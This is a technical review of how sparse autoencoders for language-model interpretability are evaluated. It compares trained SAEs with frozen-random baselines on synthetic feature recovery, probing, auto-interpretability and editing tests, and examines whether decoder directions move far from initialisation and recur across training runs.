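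Beating PCA doesn't show that an SAE has found the directions the model uses. PCA always returns the same directions for the same data, apart from their signs, as long as no two variances are equal. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs on the same activations from different random starting points, and in the five models where the runs agreed least, only 47% to 63% of latents had a close match in another run. Very different dictionaries can therefore beat PCA by the same margin.

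A dictionary can even improve its reconstruction without better matching the true features. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built artificial activations from known features to check what each SAE had learned. One type of SAE, which picks its latents more flexibly, one after another, reconstructed the data better by exploiting the overlap between features, without learning the features themselves.

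PCA also cannot address Bricken and colleagues' worry that latents may reflect the text rather than the model, because a direction that responds only to apostrophes is sparse and easy to describe in either case. PCA fits its directions to the data too, so beating it does not show whether an SAE needs fitted directions.

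## Sparse autoencoders with random, frozen weights

Korznikov and colleagues compare fully trained SAEs with baselines whose encoder or decoder vectors are held at or near random values. One baseline, whose decoder vectors can still move some way from their starting values, comes close to a trained SAE on several tests. SAEs with strictly frozen weights usually do worse, and where they don't, the test often leaves little room for a difference. These results support a narrower claim than the abstract's statement that the baselines "match fully-trained SAEs" on interpretability, probing and editing.

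### Reconstruction without the true features

Korznikov and colleagues began with artificial activations, so that they could check an SAE's directions against the right answer. They drew 3,200 random feature directions $f_i$ in a space of 100 dimensions and built each activation as

$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{3200} b_i\,c_i\,f_i,$$

where $b_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ is present and 0 if it is absent, and $c_i$ is a strength that varies around 1. On average, 20 features are present. They trained TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs on this data. (A Matryoshka SAE also trains smaller subsets of its latents to reconstruct the activation on their own.) Every SAE had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, which are the correct values and which nobody knows for a real model. The score for each true feature was its highest cosine similarity to any decoder vector.

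In the easier version, where all features were equally common, the TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. The other three SAEs explained about two thirds of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. The BatchTopK SAE had a decoder vector with a cosine similarity above 0.8 for 3 of the 3,200 features. Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its hard limit of 20 latents on every activation, which leaves less room for alternative solutions than BatchTopK's average of 20.

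In the more realistic version, the rarest features appeared in about 3 activations per million and the most common in about 6 per hundred. All four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7 to 9%, almost all of them common ones.

The low percentages understate how much the SAEs recover, because a feature that appears three times in a million activations counts as much as one that appears 60,000 times. With this spread of frequencies, the most common fraction $q$ of features accounts for about $1 - 10^{-4.3q}$ of all appearances. The top 8% account for about 55% of appearances and the top 43% for nearly 99%. An SAE that learned only the top 8% would therefore miss a little under half of the features present in a typical activation. In the version with equal frequencies, every feature accounts for the same share of appearances,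 so that result is more damaging for BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs.

The test is also harder than it looks because the 20 features present share only 100 dimensions and interfere heavily. If an encoder measures each feature by projecting the activation onto its true direction, a typical present feature has a reading of about 1, but interference gives absent features random readings with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{20/100} \approx 0.45$. About 40 of the 3,180 absent features would then have readings of at least 1, so a simple encoder could not reliably pick out the right 20 features even with the perfect dictionary.

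*SynthSAEBench* has much milder interference. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 present at a time. By the same rough calculation, fewer than one absent feature would read as high as a present one. They also make the data more like language by arranging most of the features in trees, where a specific feature such as "golden retriever" can appear only if its parent, "dog", does, and by making some features tend to occur together.

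Korznikov and colleagues repeated their test on this data and again found that TopK did best. At an L0 of 20, its average best cosine similarity was 0.64, with an explained variance of 0.90. BatchTopK reached 0.32 and 0.80, and Matryoshka was lowest on both, at 0.31 and 0.77. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's own experiments, however, Matryoshka SAEs recovered the features best of the five types tested, despite poor reconstruction. They measured recovery with the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), which pairs each latent with a different true feature and averages the cosine similarities of the pairs. The two groups used different training settings and recovery scores, and which architecture recovers features best seems to depend on both. Both groups found that explained variance is a poor guide to recovery.

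When the true factors are known, a learned dictionary can be easy to tell from a random one, even if it recovers those factors imperfectly. In a smaller synthetic test, *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) compares two starting points for classical dictionary learning, which alternates between finding sparse coefficients and improving the directions. Starting from a trained TopK SAE's decoder gave a recovery score of 0.87, compared with 0.30 for a random dictionary. The SAE start reached 0.94 within 5 rounds, while the random start needed about 50.

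### Three ways to freeze an SAE

For real activations there is no answer key, so Korznikov and colleagues compared trained SAEs with three baselines.

| Baseline | What stays random | What training can change |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen Decoder | The decoder vectors | The encoder |
| Frozen Encoder | The encoder vectors | The firing thresholds and the decoder |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | The decoder vectors, approximately | The encoder, and each decoder vector within a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its start |

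In the Frozen Decoder, the directions are random but the encoder learns when to use each one. A latent can therefore learn to fire on French text even though the vector it adds to the reconstruction has nothing to do with French. In the Frozen Encoder, each latent fires when the activation points far enough along a random direction, and training can adjust only this threshold and what the latent adds to the reconstruction. The Soft-Frozen Decoder allows each decoder vector to turn up to about 37 degrees from its starting direction. If a training step takes a vector past that limit, the training code moves it back to the limit.

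The starting vectors were either isotropic or drawn with the covariance of real activations, like the two kinds of random perturbation. In their main charts, Korznikov and colleagues used whichever version performed better for each baseline, which was the covariance version for the Frozen Decoder and the isotropic one for the other two.

Korznikov and colleagues used activations from layers 12 and 19 of Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, and from layer 16 of the 32-layer Llama-3-8B. Each SAE had 32 times as many latents as the activation has entries (73,728 for Gemma and 131,072 for Llama) and was trained on 500 million tokens of web text. The trained SAEs and baselines received the same data in the same order, with the same training settings. Most of the results below are for an L0 of 160, where they repeated the main measurements with three random seeds.

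### Probing, editing and interpretability

Besides explained variance, they used three tests of the latents. For auto-interpretability, GPT-4o-mini graded 200 randomly chosen latents on 100 passages each. Half of the passages activated the latent, so guessing would score 0.5.

For sparse probing, they used SAEBench's test, which covers concepts such as a person's profession or the language of a text. The score is the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the single best latent for the concept, and guessing again scores 0.5. They also tested classifiers that use the five best latents.

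The editing test, RAVEL, measures whether changing latents can change one fact without disturbing others. To change the country associated with Paris, for example, the experimenters encode the model's activations for "Paris" and "Tokyo" and train a mask that selects which latent values to copy from Tokyo to Paris. After a good edit, the model outputs Japan as the country Paris is in but still outputs French as the language spoken there. The RAVEL score averages how often the target attribute changes and how often the others stay the same.

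The table gives the results for BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B.

| SAE | Explained variance | Auto-interpretability | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.90 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.785 | 0.88 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen Decoder, covariance | 0.570 | no average given | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
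| Frozen Decoder, isotropic | 0.430 | no average given | 0.669 | 0.768 | 0.562 |
| Frozen Encoder, isotropic | 0.475 | about 30% of latents above 0.7 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |
| Frozen Encoder, covariance | 0.112 | no average given | 0.609 | 0.682 | 0.400 |

### Which baseline matches

The abstract reports scores of 0.90 for trained SAEs and 0.87 for the baselines on interpretability, 0.72 and 0.69 on probing, and 0.72 and 0.73 on editing. No single baseline achieved all three scores. The Soft-Frozen Decoder produced the interpretability and editing scores, while the Frozen Decoder, which scored only 0.554 on editing, produced the probing score. The main text gives the baseline interpretability score as 0.88 instead of 0.87. Choosing the best baseline for each test is a reasonable way to check whether the test can be passed without full training, but it does not show that any one SAE with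 random parts is as good as a trained one.

The Soft-Frozen Decoder comes closest overall to a trained SAE, but it leaves about 45% more variance unexplained (21.5%, compared with 14.8%). Korznikov and colleagues point out that it matches the explained variance of a fully trained ReLU SAE, but ReLU is an older and weaker architecture. How surprising its scores are also depends on how much they come from its random starting directions and how much from the movement it is allowed.

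Strictly frozen decoders do much worse at reconstruction. The better of the two leaves 43% of the variance unexplained, almost three times as much as the trained SAE. Both frozen decoders also lose most of the trained SAE's advantage in editing. This makes sense because an edit adds and removes decoder vectors, and if those vectors are random, changing one latent changes many unrelated things.

Probing and auto-interpretability depend only on when the latents fire, and the Frozen Decoder still trains the encoder that determines this, so its probing score is weaker evidence against SAEs than it appears. The Frozen Encoder is the more relevant control, and it scores lowest of the three. Only about 30% of its latents have an interpretability score above 0.7, while the trained SAE's average score is 0.90.

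Some Frozen Encoder latents are still interpretable, and Korznikov and colleagues show one with a coherent description. A random direction in a trained model's activation space can pick out recognisable text because the activations contain what the model has learned. Some of the 73,728 latents will also line up with a given concept by chance, as Korznikov and colleagues note when discussing the probing results.

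### One latent or five

Korznikov and colleagues found that the baselines remain close to the trained SAE when the classifier can use five latents instead of one. Across the three sites and two architectures, the best baseline scored 3.0% to 7.9% below the trained SAE in this test. The test matters because an SAE may represent a concept with a group of latents, so testing them one at a time could miss what it has learned. Korznikov and colleagues also defend the single-latent test on the grounds that researchers label and steer with individual latents.

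The baselines look worse in the layer-12 table. The trained SAE's lead over the Soft-Frozen Decoder grows from 0.062 with one latent to 0.126 with five, and its lead over the better Frozen Decoder grows from 0.029 to 0.052. According to the caption of the paper's five-latent chart, the gaps are larger and learned latents may combine better. In SAEBench, the lead of ordinary SAEs over PCA grew in the same way. The baselines therefore seem to compare most favourably in one-latent probing.

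### How a random dictionary reconstructs activations

An explained variance of 0.43 from an isotropic random dictionary looks impressive, but the number of directions available is enough to account for it. Take an activation, subtract the average and scale the result to length 1. Let $c_j$ be its cosine similarity to decoder vector $j$. Suppose that the encoder picks the $k$ decoder vectors with the highest cosines, and uses each in proportion to its cosine. The parts that point along the activation all add up, while the parts at right angles to it are random and partly cancel. With the best overall scaling,

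$$\text{explained variance} \approx \frac{S}{1+S}, \qquad S = \sum_{j\,\text{picked}} c_j^2.$$

In 2,304 dimensions, a typical squared cosine is 1/2,304. The best 160 of 73,728 random directions have squared cosines about ten times as large, so $S$ is about 0.69 and the explained variance is about 0.41. For Llama's 4,096 dimensions and 131,072 latents, the same calculation gives an explained variance of about 0.30.

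With BatchTopK, the isotropic Frozen Decoder explained 0.43 and 0.40 of the variance at the two Gemma layers and 0.27 for Llama. The calculation comes close to all three measured values without using any information about the activations, because an isotropic dictionary lines up equally well with every vector. So this baseline explains about as much variance as choosing the nearest random directions would, and its learned encoder seems to add little. Choosing the nearest directions also let adaptive PCA explain much more noise than fixed PCA.

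Drawing the random directions from a distribution with the same covariance as the activations raises the score to 0.57 at layer 12. The remaining gap to 0.85 measures what learned directions contribute beyond the general spread of the activations, at least for an SAE with this encoder and L0. Korznikov and colleagues similarly suggest that the encoder mainly learns to select from an expressive random dictionary, but they have not confirmed this hypothesis.

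### Ties and significance tests

Korznikov and colleagues compared trained SAEs with five versions of the baselines, for two architectures at three sites, giving 30 comparisons per metric. In one-sided t-tests on three seeds each, the trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 on one-latent probing and 20 on editing. They say the gap is not significant in roughly a quarter of the probing and editing comparisons, but by their counts it is 19 of 60, nearly a third.

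The trained SAE was significantly better than the Soft-Frozen Decoder in two of six probing comparisons and in none of the editing comparisons. It was significantly better than the strictly frozen baselines in 19 of 24 probing comparisons and 20 of 24 editing comparisons. The evidence that frozen baselines match trained SAEs therefore comes mostly from the Soft-Frozen Decoder.

A gap that isn't significant also doesn't prove equality, especially with three seeds. The headline probing scores are 0.721 for the trained SAE (standard deviation 0.026) and 0.692 for the Frozen Decoder (standard deviation 0.014). A rough 95% confidence interval for the trained SAE's lead runs from −0.02 to 0.08. The data are therefore compatible with no lead and with one more than a third as large as the baseline's margin over guessing. Showing that two SAEs match would require choosing in advance the largest difference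 that doesn't matter, then showing that the true difference is smaller. The auto-interpretability scores come from a single run, so they have no error estimate across seeds.

### Editing scores that cannot fall far

One of the Llama baselines, the JumpReLU Frozen Decoder with covariance-shaped directions, failed to train. Its explained variance is 0.000, and its probing accuracy is 0.500, which is chance level. It still scores 0.485 on editing, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained JumpReLU SAE.

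This is probably because the RAVEL score is an average of two parts. An edit that does nothing never changes the target attribute, so it scores 0 on the first part. It leaves almost every other attribute alone, so it scores nearly 1 on the second, for an average of about 0.5. A collapsed SAE whose latents never fire has no values to copy, so its edits would do nothing.

On Llama, the trained SAEs score 0.527 and 0.533, only about 0.04 to 0.05 above the collapsed SAE. At layer 19 of Gemma, every SAE scores between 0.491 and 0.512. At both sites, a close result between trained and frozen SAEs mostly means that neither can edit much. SAEBench's RAVEL data were also designed around Gemma-2-2B, so the Llama scores may be low partly because the test doesn't suit that model well.

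Layer 12 of Gemma is the only site where editing clearly works. If a useless edit scores about 0.5, the better Frozen Decoder there achieves roughly a quarter of the trained SAE's margin above that score, the isotropic Frozen Encoder nearly two thirds, and the Soft-Frozen Decoder all of it. This last result is Korznikov and colleagues' strongest evidence, because the test could have separated the Soft-Frozen Decoder from the trained SAE at this site and did not.

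Scores can also fall below 0.5 when an edit disrupts attributes it should leave alone, as with the covariance version of the Frozen Encoder, which scored 0.400. Reporting the two halves of the average separately would show whether a failed edit also disrupted other attributes.

### An audit of the tests

Nobody appears to have published a direct reply to Korznikov and colleagues. The closest work is David Chanin's *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, which he describes as complementary to theirs. He examines whether each SAEBench test gives the same result when repeated, distinguishes between SAEs, and tracks the true features when these are known.

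He also tested two damaged versions of a published Gemma SAE with about 16,000 latents, without further training. In one, he shuffled the decoder vectors among the latents, so each latent fires as before but adds the wrong direction. In the other, he replaced the weights with random ones and chose a threshold that gave almost the same L0 as the original, about 125.

| SAE | Probing, five latents | Auto-interpretability | Editing |
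|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.858 | 0.790 | 0.697 |
| Shuffled decoder | 0.857 | 0.790 | 0.290 |
| Random weights | 0.744 | 0.694 | 0.291 |

Shuffling the decoder leaves probing and auto-interpretability scores unchanged, which confirms that neither test measures the decoder. A good score on either test therefore cannot show that an SAE has found the directions a model uses. The result supports Korznikov and colleagues' general criticism of the tests, but it also explains why their Frozen Decoder does relatively well at probing.

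The random SAE does much worse than the original on all three tests, by many times the variation between repeated runs, so the tests can detect when an SAE has learned nothing. But 0.744 is a high probing score for random weights, and Chanin warns that someone might mistake such an SAE for a weak but meaningful one. The score is close to the 0.731 that Korznikov and colleagues obtained from their isotropic Frozen Encoder, although the two groups used somewhat different sets of texts. If about 0.73 is the realistic floor for five-latent probing, the better Frozen Decoder's 0.797 is a little over halfway between that floor and the trained SAE's 0.849.

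### Noise and discrimination

To measure noise, Chanin ran each test five times on a single published SAE, changing only the random seed. If $s$ is the standard deviation of the five scores, two SAEs tested once each must differ by about

$$|\Delta|^* = t_{0.025,\,4}\, s\sqrt{2} \approx 3.93\,s$$

before the difference is significant at the 5% level. The threshold is 0.035 for one-latent probing, 0.016 for auto-interpretability and 0.004 for the editing score.

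Korznikov and colleagues' headline probing gap of 0.029 would thus be too small to interpret from single runs. Their interpretability gap of 0.02 is just above Chanin's threshold, but that threshold is based on scoring 1,000 latents per run. Korznikov and colleagues scored 200. With that many, Chanin found a standard deviation of about 0.010, which would raise the threshold to about 0.04.

For editing, by contrast, repeated tests of the same SAE have a standard deviation of only 0.001, while the trained BatchTopK SAEs of Korznikov and colleagues have a standard deviation of 0.049 across seeds at layer 12. Presumably most of that variation comes from retraining the SAE, so more training runs would do more to settle the editing comparison than more test runs.

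A test with little noise might still fail to separate good SAEs from bad ones. To measure this separation, Chanin trained two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs with different values of $k$, scored them repeatedly during training, and divided the spread between the four SAEs by the fluctuation within each run. The ratio was 14.2 for explained variance, 4.2 for one-latent probing, 2.6 for editing and 1.8 for auto-interpretability. Trained SAEs beat the baselines in every comparison on explained variance, and the baselines come closest on the tests with the lowest ratios.

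This pattern may arise because the weaker tests miss real differences in quality, or because explained variance precisely measures something that has little to do with quality. Korznikov and colleagues' synthetic results make the second explanation hard to dismiss, because their SAEs had nearly equal explained variance but very different dictionaries.

Chanin trained 35 SAEs on *SynthSAEBench*, where the true features are known, and checked whether those with better dictionaries, as measured by MCC, also scored higher on an imitation of sparse probing. They generally did, with rank correlations of 0.49 to 0.76 for concepts that match a single feature the SAE had room to learn. But the test reached its ceiling early. With 16 latents, nearly every SAE scored above 0.99 on those concepts, although their MCC values ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. He could not check auto-interpretability or RAVEL this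 way because they require real text and a real language model, so two of the tests on which the baselines are supposed to match trained SAEs have not been validated against known features.

Two SAEBench tests did worse, and Chanin recommends using neither. Spurious correlation removal measures how well deleting a few latents removes an unwanted association from a classifier. It scored a perfect dictionary below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. Targeted probe perturbation checks whether deleting latents damages one classifier but not others. When it deleted 50 or more latents, SAEs scored lower the longer they trained. Korznikov and colleagues did not rely on either test.

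The best test in the audit was a version of sparse probing from *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. It uses 113 datasets instead of 5, and its threshold for one latent is 0.004. Rerunning the frozen baselines on it would show whether they really do slightly worse at probing.

### The same control on satellite data

*Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* used both PCA and a Frozen Decoder as controls on its satellite data, in which each vector describes a 10-metre square of land. Language models cannot easily grade latents from this kind of data, so the researchers compared the latents with existing maps of features such as forests, water and roads. They sorted the maps' categories into 20 groups and counted how many groups each latent could help to identify.

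On one of the two datasets, 88% of the trained latents aligned with at most one group, while the median entry of the original vectors aligned with 12. The Frozen Decoder's latents were similarly selective, so this result alone is not good evidence that the SAE had separated the concepts. Both sets of latents also varied over much shorter distances on the ground than the original entries did. The researchers conclude that both properties follow from sparsity and not from a learned dictionary.

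The trained SAEs had much better reconstruction, leaving an eighth as much variance unexplained as the Frozen Decoder on the same dataset. As with language models, the Frozen Decoder's encoder was free to learn, so its selective latents can't be taken as evidence that random firing patterns would do equally well. A high count of selective latents is also easy to misread. Most of the trained latents aligned with none of the 20 groups, and these could represent finer concepts than the maps contain or nothing in particular.

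### Limits and a protocol for new SAEs

Korznikov and colleagues present their findings as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves. They acknowledge that their synthetic features occur independently, unlike those in real networks, but argue that more realistic data would only make recovery harder. They tested standard SAEs but not related methods such as transcoders, which predict a layer's output from its input, and they do not claim that the gaps would be the same size for those methods.

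They also repeated the comparison with TopK SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma, where the frozen baselines again stayed competitive. They infer that TopK's success with synthetic features is an artefact of the simplified setting, but this doesn't follow. If their main argument is right, these tests cannot detect whether an SAE has recovered the true features, so a TopK SAE could have recovered many more of Gemma's features than its frozen counterpart without a large difference in score.

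For anyone who cites standard tests as evidence that a new type of SAE learns meaningful features, Korznikov and colleagues recommend the following steps:

1. Train all three baselines with the same data and settings as the new SAE, using covariance-shaped directions for the Frozen Decoder and isotropic ones for the others.
2. Run every test used to support the claim on the baselines too.
3. Use several random seeds where possible.
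4. Report the gap on each test separately instead of giving a single pass or fail.

Each of their SAEs took about 12 hours on one GPU, which is little compute by the standards of the field. The covariance-shaped Frozen Decoder that they recommend is also the one that collapsed on Llama with JumpReLU, so a user has to check that the baseline reconstructs something before comparing with it. For editing, adding the score of an edit that changes nothing would show how much room the test leaves for improvement. Including an SAE with entirely random weights, such as Chanin's, would also help, because each of the three baselines has at least one part that learns.

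## How far trained dictionaries move from random ones

The Soft-Frozen Decoder nearly matches a trained SAE on several tests, although its decoder vectors can turn at most about 37 degrees from their random starting directions. Korznikov and colleagues designed it because they suspected that the decoder vectors of ordinary SAEs don't move much either. If they are right, many of the directions presented as learned features are slightly adjusted random vectors. Researchers can test this without a list of true features by measuring how far the vectors turn and whether separate training runs turn them towards the same directions.

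### Lazy training

Korznikov and colleagues take the term "lazy training" from research on neural networks that greatly reduce their loss while their weights stay close to their random starting values. They saw signs of this in a JumpReLU SAE with an L0 of 160. Its explained variance reached 0.80 after 5% of training and 0.82 after 10%, against a final 0.86. They report that most decoder vectors were still close to their starting directions at both points. They infer that SAEs reconstruct activations mainly through "vanishingly small adjustments" to random vectors, without discovering new directions.

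The paper is inconsistent about how close the vectors stayed. The text puts the cosine similarities at 10% of training near 0.8, but the caption of the histograms describes them as strongly concentrated near 1.0. A cosine similarity of 0.8 means a vector has turned 37 degrees, compared with only 11 degrees for 0.98. The histograms also stop at 10% of training, so they don't show where the vectors ended up. The rest of training also made a difference, since going from 0.80 to 0.86 removes 30% of the remaining error.

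The frozen baselines suggest that the early movement matters a great deal. JumpReLU SAEs with frozen isotropic decoder vectors explained at most 46% of the variance at any of the three sites, even after full training. The SAE with free vectors explained 80% after a twentieth of its training.

### What a 37-degree turn allows

Korznikov and colleagues also give a mathematical argument that the Soft-Frozen Decoder cannot find real features. If a decoder vector must keep a cosine similarity of at least $\tau$ with its starting direction, it can only reach a small patch around that direction, called a spherical cap. Now take a feature direction $y$ that has no connection with the starting directions. For one of the $m$ decoder vectors to point exactly along $y$, $y$ must lie in one of the $m$ caps. In $d$ dimensions, the probability of this is at most

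$$m\,e^{-d\tau^2/2} = 73{,}728 \times e^{-737} \approx 5 \times 10^{-316}$$

for their Gemma SAEs, with $d = 2{,}304$ and $\tau = 0.8$. They conclude that the baseline must get its scores by efficiently combining nearly fixed random directions.

The bound is valid, but it rules out only exact alignment. The constraint still allows a decoder vector to point a long way towards a feature, as the following calculation shows. (These figures come from geometry and are not measurements of trained SAEs.) Let $s$ be a vector's starting direction and $y$ a feature at right angles to it. The vector

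$$v = 0.8\,s + 0.6\,y$$

satisfies the constraint and has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the feature. For a random vector in 2,304 dimensions, the typical value is $1/\sqrt{2304} \approx 0.02$, so the turn makes the alignment about 29 times as strong. With 73,728 starting directions to choose from, the closest one already has a cosine similarity of about 0.09 with any given feature, and a vector that starts there can reach 0.67.

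Under the constraint, two decoder vectors that start at right angles can each turn 37 degrees towards the other, leaving 16 degrees between them, a cosine similarity of 0.96. Two unrelated starting directions can therefore become near-duplicates.

An SAE can also use several latents for one feature. If $k$ decoder vectors each have a cosine similarity of 0.6 with $y$ and are otherwise unrelated, the cosine similarity between their sum and $y$ is $0.6/\sqrt{0.36 + 0.64/k}$. This is 0.83 for four vectors and 0.92 for ten, but each extra latent counts toward the SAE's L0.

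These results don't show that a single Soft-Frozen latent can recover a typical feature. A cosine similarity of 0.67 is below the thresholds of 0.7 or 0.8 that researchers often use, and anyone who labels or steers with single latents needs a close match. But a 37-degree turn is not negligible, since it moves the tip of a vector by 63% of its length.

Korznikov and colleagues also tried stricter limits on BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The table compares the SAEs' explained variance with what the geometry allows.

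| Minimum cosine similarity to start | Largest turn | Highest possible cosine similarity with a perpendicular feature | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Frozen Decoder, isotropic) | 0° | 0 | 0.430 |
| 0.95 | 18° | 0.31 | 0.691 |
| 0.90 | 26° | 0.44 | 0.734 |
| 0.80 | 37° | 0.60 | 0.785 |
| No limit (fully trained) | any | 1 | 0.852 |

Letting the frozen directions turn by up to 18 degrees closes 62% of the gap in explained variance between the frozen and the fully trained SAE. Drawing the frozen directions with the covariance of the activations closes only about a third of the gap, so the small turns do more than match the spread of the activations. The editing score also rises, from 0.562 when the directions are frozen to 0.681 when they can turn by up to 18 degrees. Korznikov and colleagues emphasize that probing and editing scores fall little when the limit tightens from 0.8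 to 0.95, which supports their criticism of these tests. But the same results show that small movements produce much of the improvement from training.

### Agreement by chance

If training moves decoder vectors towards features that really exist in the activations, runs with different random starting values should move them towards the same directions. A common measure of this is the mean maximum cosine similarity (MMCS). For dictionaries $A$ and $B$ with $m$ decoder vectors each, it is

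$$\text{MMCS}(A,B) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max_j \cos(a_i, b_j).$$

The score is the average similarity between each vector in $A$ and its nearest neighbour in $B$. Two identical dictionaries score 1 even if their latents are in a different order.

Random dictionaries score above zero because each vector has $m$ chances to find a close neighbour. The cosine similarity between two random directions in $d$ dimensions is approximately normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{d}$, so it exceeds $t$ with a probability of roughly $e^{-dt^2/2}$. Among $m$ candidates, about one exceeds $t$ when $m\,e^{-dt^2/2} = 1$, which gives

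$$t \approx \sqrt{\frac{2\ln m}{d}}.$$

For the Gemma SAEs, with $m = 73{,}728$ and $d = 2{,}304$, this is $\sqrt{22.4/2304} \approx 0.099$. The formula slightly overestimates the average maximum, which is closer to 0.090. Chance agreement is much higher in spaces with fewer dimensions, so raw MMCS values from different models are not comparable.

Two dictionaries can score at chance level even if training has moved both towards the same features. Suppose two Gemma-sized SAEs each have one latent for every feature, and each latent has a cosine similarity of 0.2 with its feature, about ten times the typical chance value. If the latents are otherwise unrelated, the two for the same feature have a cosine similarity of only about $0.2^2 = 0.04$ with each other. Each will usually be closer to some unrelated latent in the other SAE, with a cosine similarity of around 0.09, so the MMCS hardly changes.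 A random vector has to turn by only about 11 degrees to reach a cosine similarity of 0.2 with a feature. If the latents turned by the 37 degrees that the Soft-Frozen Decoder allows, the two for the same feature could reach 0.36 with each other, which would be easy to detect.

### Reconstruction converges first

Two papers from workshops at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, compare agreement between runs with this kind of chance level. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu trained SAEs on the 128-dimensional activations of a small transformer that does arithmetic modulo 113. Reconstruction loss stopped improving by epoch 20 (20 passes through the training data), when the MMCS between runs was still indistinguishable from that of random dictionaries. The MMCS then rose for more than 1,000 epochs and levelled off at 0.73 for TopK SAEs, or 2.44 times chance.

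Liu found the same delay in three Pythia models. At layer 21 of Pythia-410M, SAEs of various sizes eventually reached 4.3 to 4.7 times chance. The apparent difference in stability between smaller and larger dictionaries disappeared with enough training.

These multiples depend on the chance level as well as on agreement, so the higher ones for the Pythia SAEs don't mean that those SAEs agreed more closely. In the arithmetic model, an MMCS of 0.73 is 2.44 times chance, so chance was about 0.30 and perfect agreement would have been only 3.3 times chance. Pythia-410M has 1,024-dimensional activations. If its SAEs had between 1,000 and 10,000 latents, chance was about 0.10 to 0.12, and Liu's multiples correspond to an MMCS of roughly 0.45 to 0.55.

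Liu's chance level is also calculated for isotropic dictionaries, so it may be too easy to beat. If two random dictionaries share the covariance $\Sigma$ of the activations, the typical squared cosine similarity between their vectors is about $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma^2)/\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)^2$ instead of $1/d$. If the variance falls in proportion to $1/i$ across 1,024 directions, the typical cosine similarity is about 5.5 times the isotropic value. Part of the rise in agreement could therefore come from decoder vectors moving towards the directions in which activations vary most, without the dictionaries learning the same features.

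The other workshop paper, *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders*, reports that when an SAE trains on stored activations with limited compute, reconstruction can appear to have converged while the similarity between decoders is within 1.5% of chance. Longer training made the decoder vectors more similar, but scores on tests of whether the latents fire on the same inputs and have the same effects lagged behind.

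High agreement can also be temporary. Liu found that reviving latents that had stopped firing, a common step in SAE training, raised the MMCS to 0.888 at epoch 10, but it then fell below the level of runs without this step. Liu regards the spike as an artefact of training, so a single measurement early in a run can be misleading.

A larger experiment shows the same order of events in a more realistic setting. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million activations with reference SAEs trained on 500 million. Loss recovered was only modestly lower than the reference with 5 million activations and generally very close to it with 25 million or more. For BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, however, 2% of latents strictly matched one in the reference SAE with 5 million activations, and 29% did with 50 million.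 Loss recovered probably exaggerates the contrast, since it tends to make SAEs look more faithful than they are.

### Which latents recur

An average such as the MMCS can be the same for a dictionary in which every latent has a mediocre match and one in which half match closely and half not at all. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared latents individually. They paired the latents of two SAEs one-to-one to maximize the average cosine similarity, once using the encoder vectors and once using the decoder vectors. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

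Two TopK SAEs trained on an MLP of Pythia-160M, each with 32,768 latents, shared 42% of their latents. They were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in their random initialization. The matches between latents fell into two clear groups, one close and one poor. Chance cannot account for the close group, since the nearest of 32,768 random directions to a given direction in 768 dimensions typically has a cosine similarity of only about 0.15.

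These shared latents cannot have stayed close to their starting directions. If two decoder vectors move equally far towards a common direction at right angles to both starting points, and end with a cosine similarity of 0.7 to each other, each has turned by about 57 degrees. Korznikov and colleagues trained for 500 million tokens, a sixteenth as long, so with more training many of their decoder vectors might have moved much further. Paulo and Belrose also found that longer training increases the overlap.

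More training may not make every latent recur. Across nine Pythia-160M runs, about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE appeared in none of the other eight. This share fell slowly as Paulo and Belrose added runs, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero. SAEs with more latents or a higher $k$ overlapped less, and those with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of them. ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs.

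A latent that doesn't recur in other runs can still be easy to interpret. One such latent fired on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865. Its counterpart in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of 0.10 with it and fired on characters inside longer words. On average, though, latents that recurred in more runs had higher scores.

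Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) measured recurrence more precisely in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* by training 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 latents, on layer 7 of GPT-2. Counting a decoder cosine similarity of at least 0.7 as a match, they found that a latent had a match in about 75% of the other runs on average. Most latents recurred either in nearly every run or in almost none. The 75% average is higher than the figure for Pythia-160M, possibly because the dictionary is smaller or because the model and site are different.

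Gerasimov and colleagues separately tested the effects of removing stable latents, which recur across training runs with different random starts, and unstable ones. Unstable latents fire less than half as often, so they removed four of them for every stable latent. Removing the stable latents still reduced explained variance and harmed the model's predictions much more. At least in these SAEs, good reconstruction depends mainly on the directions that recur across runs.

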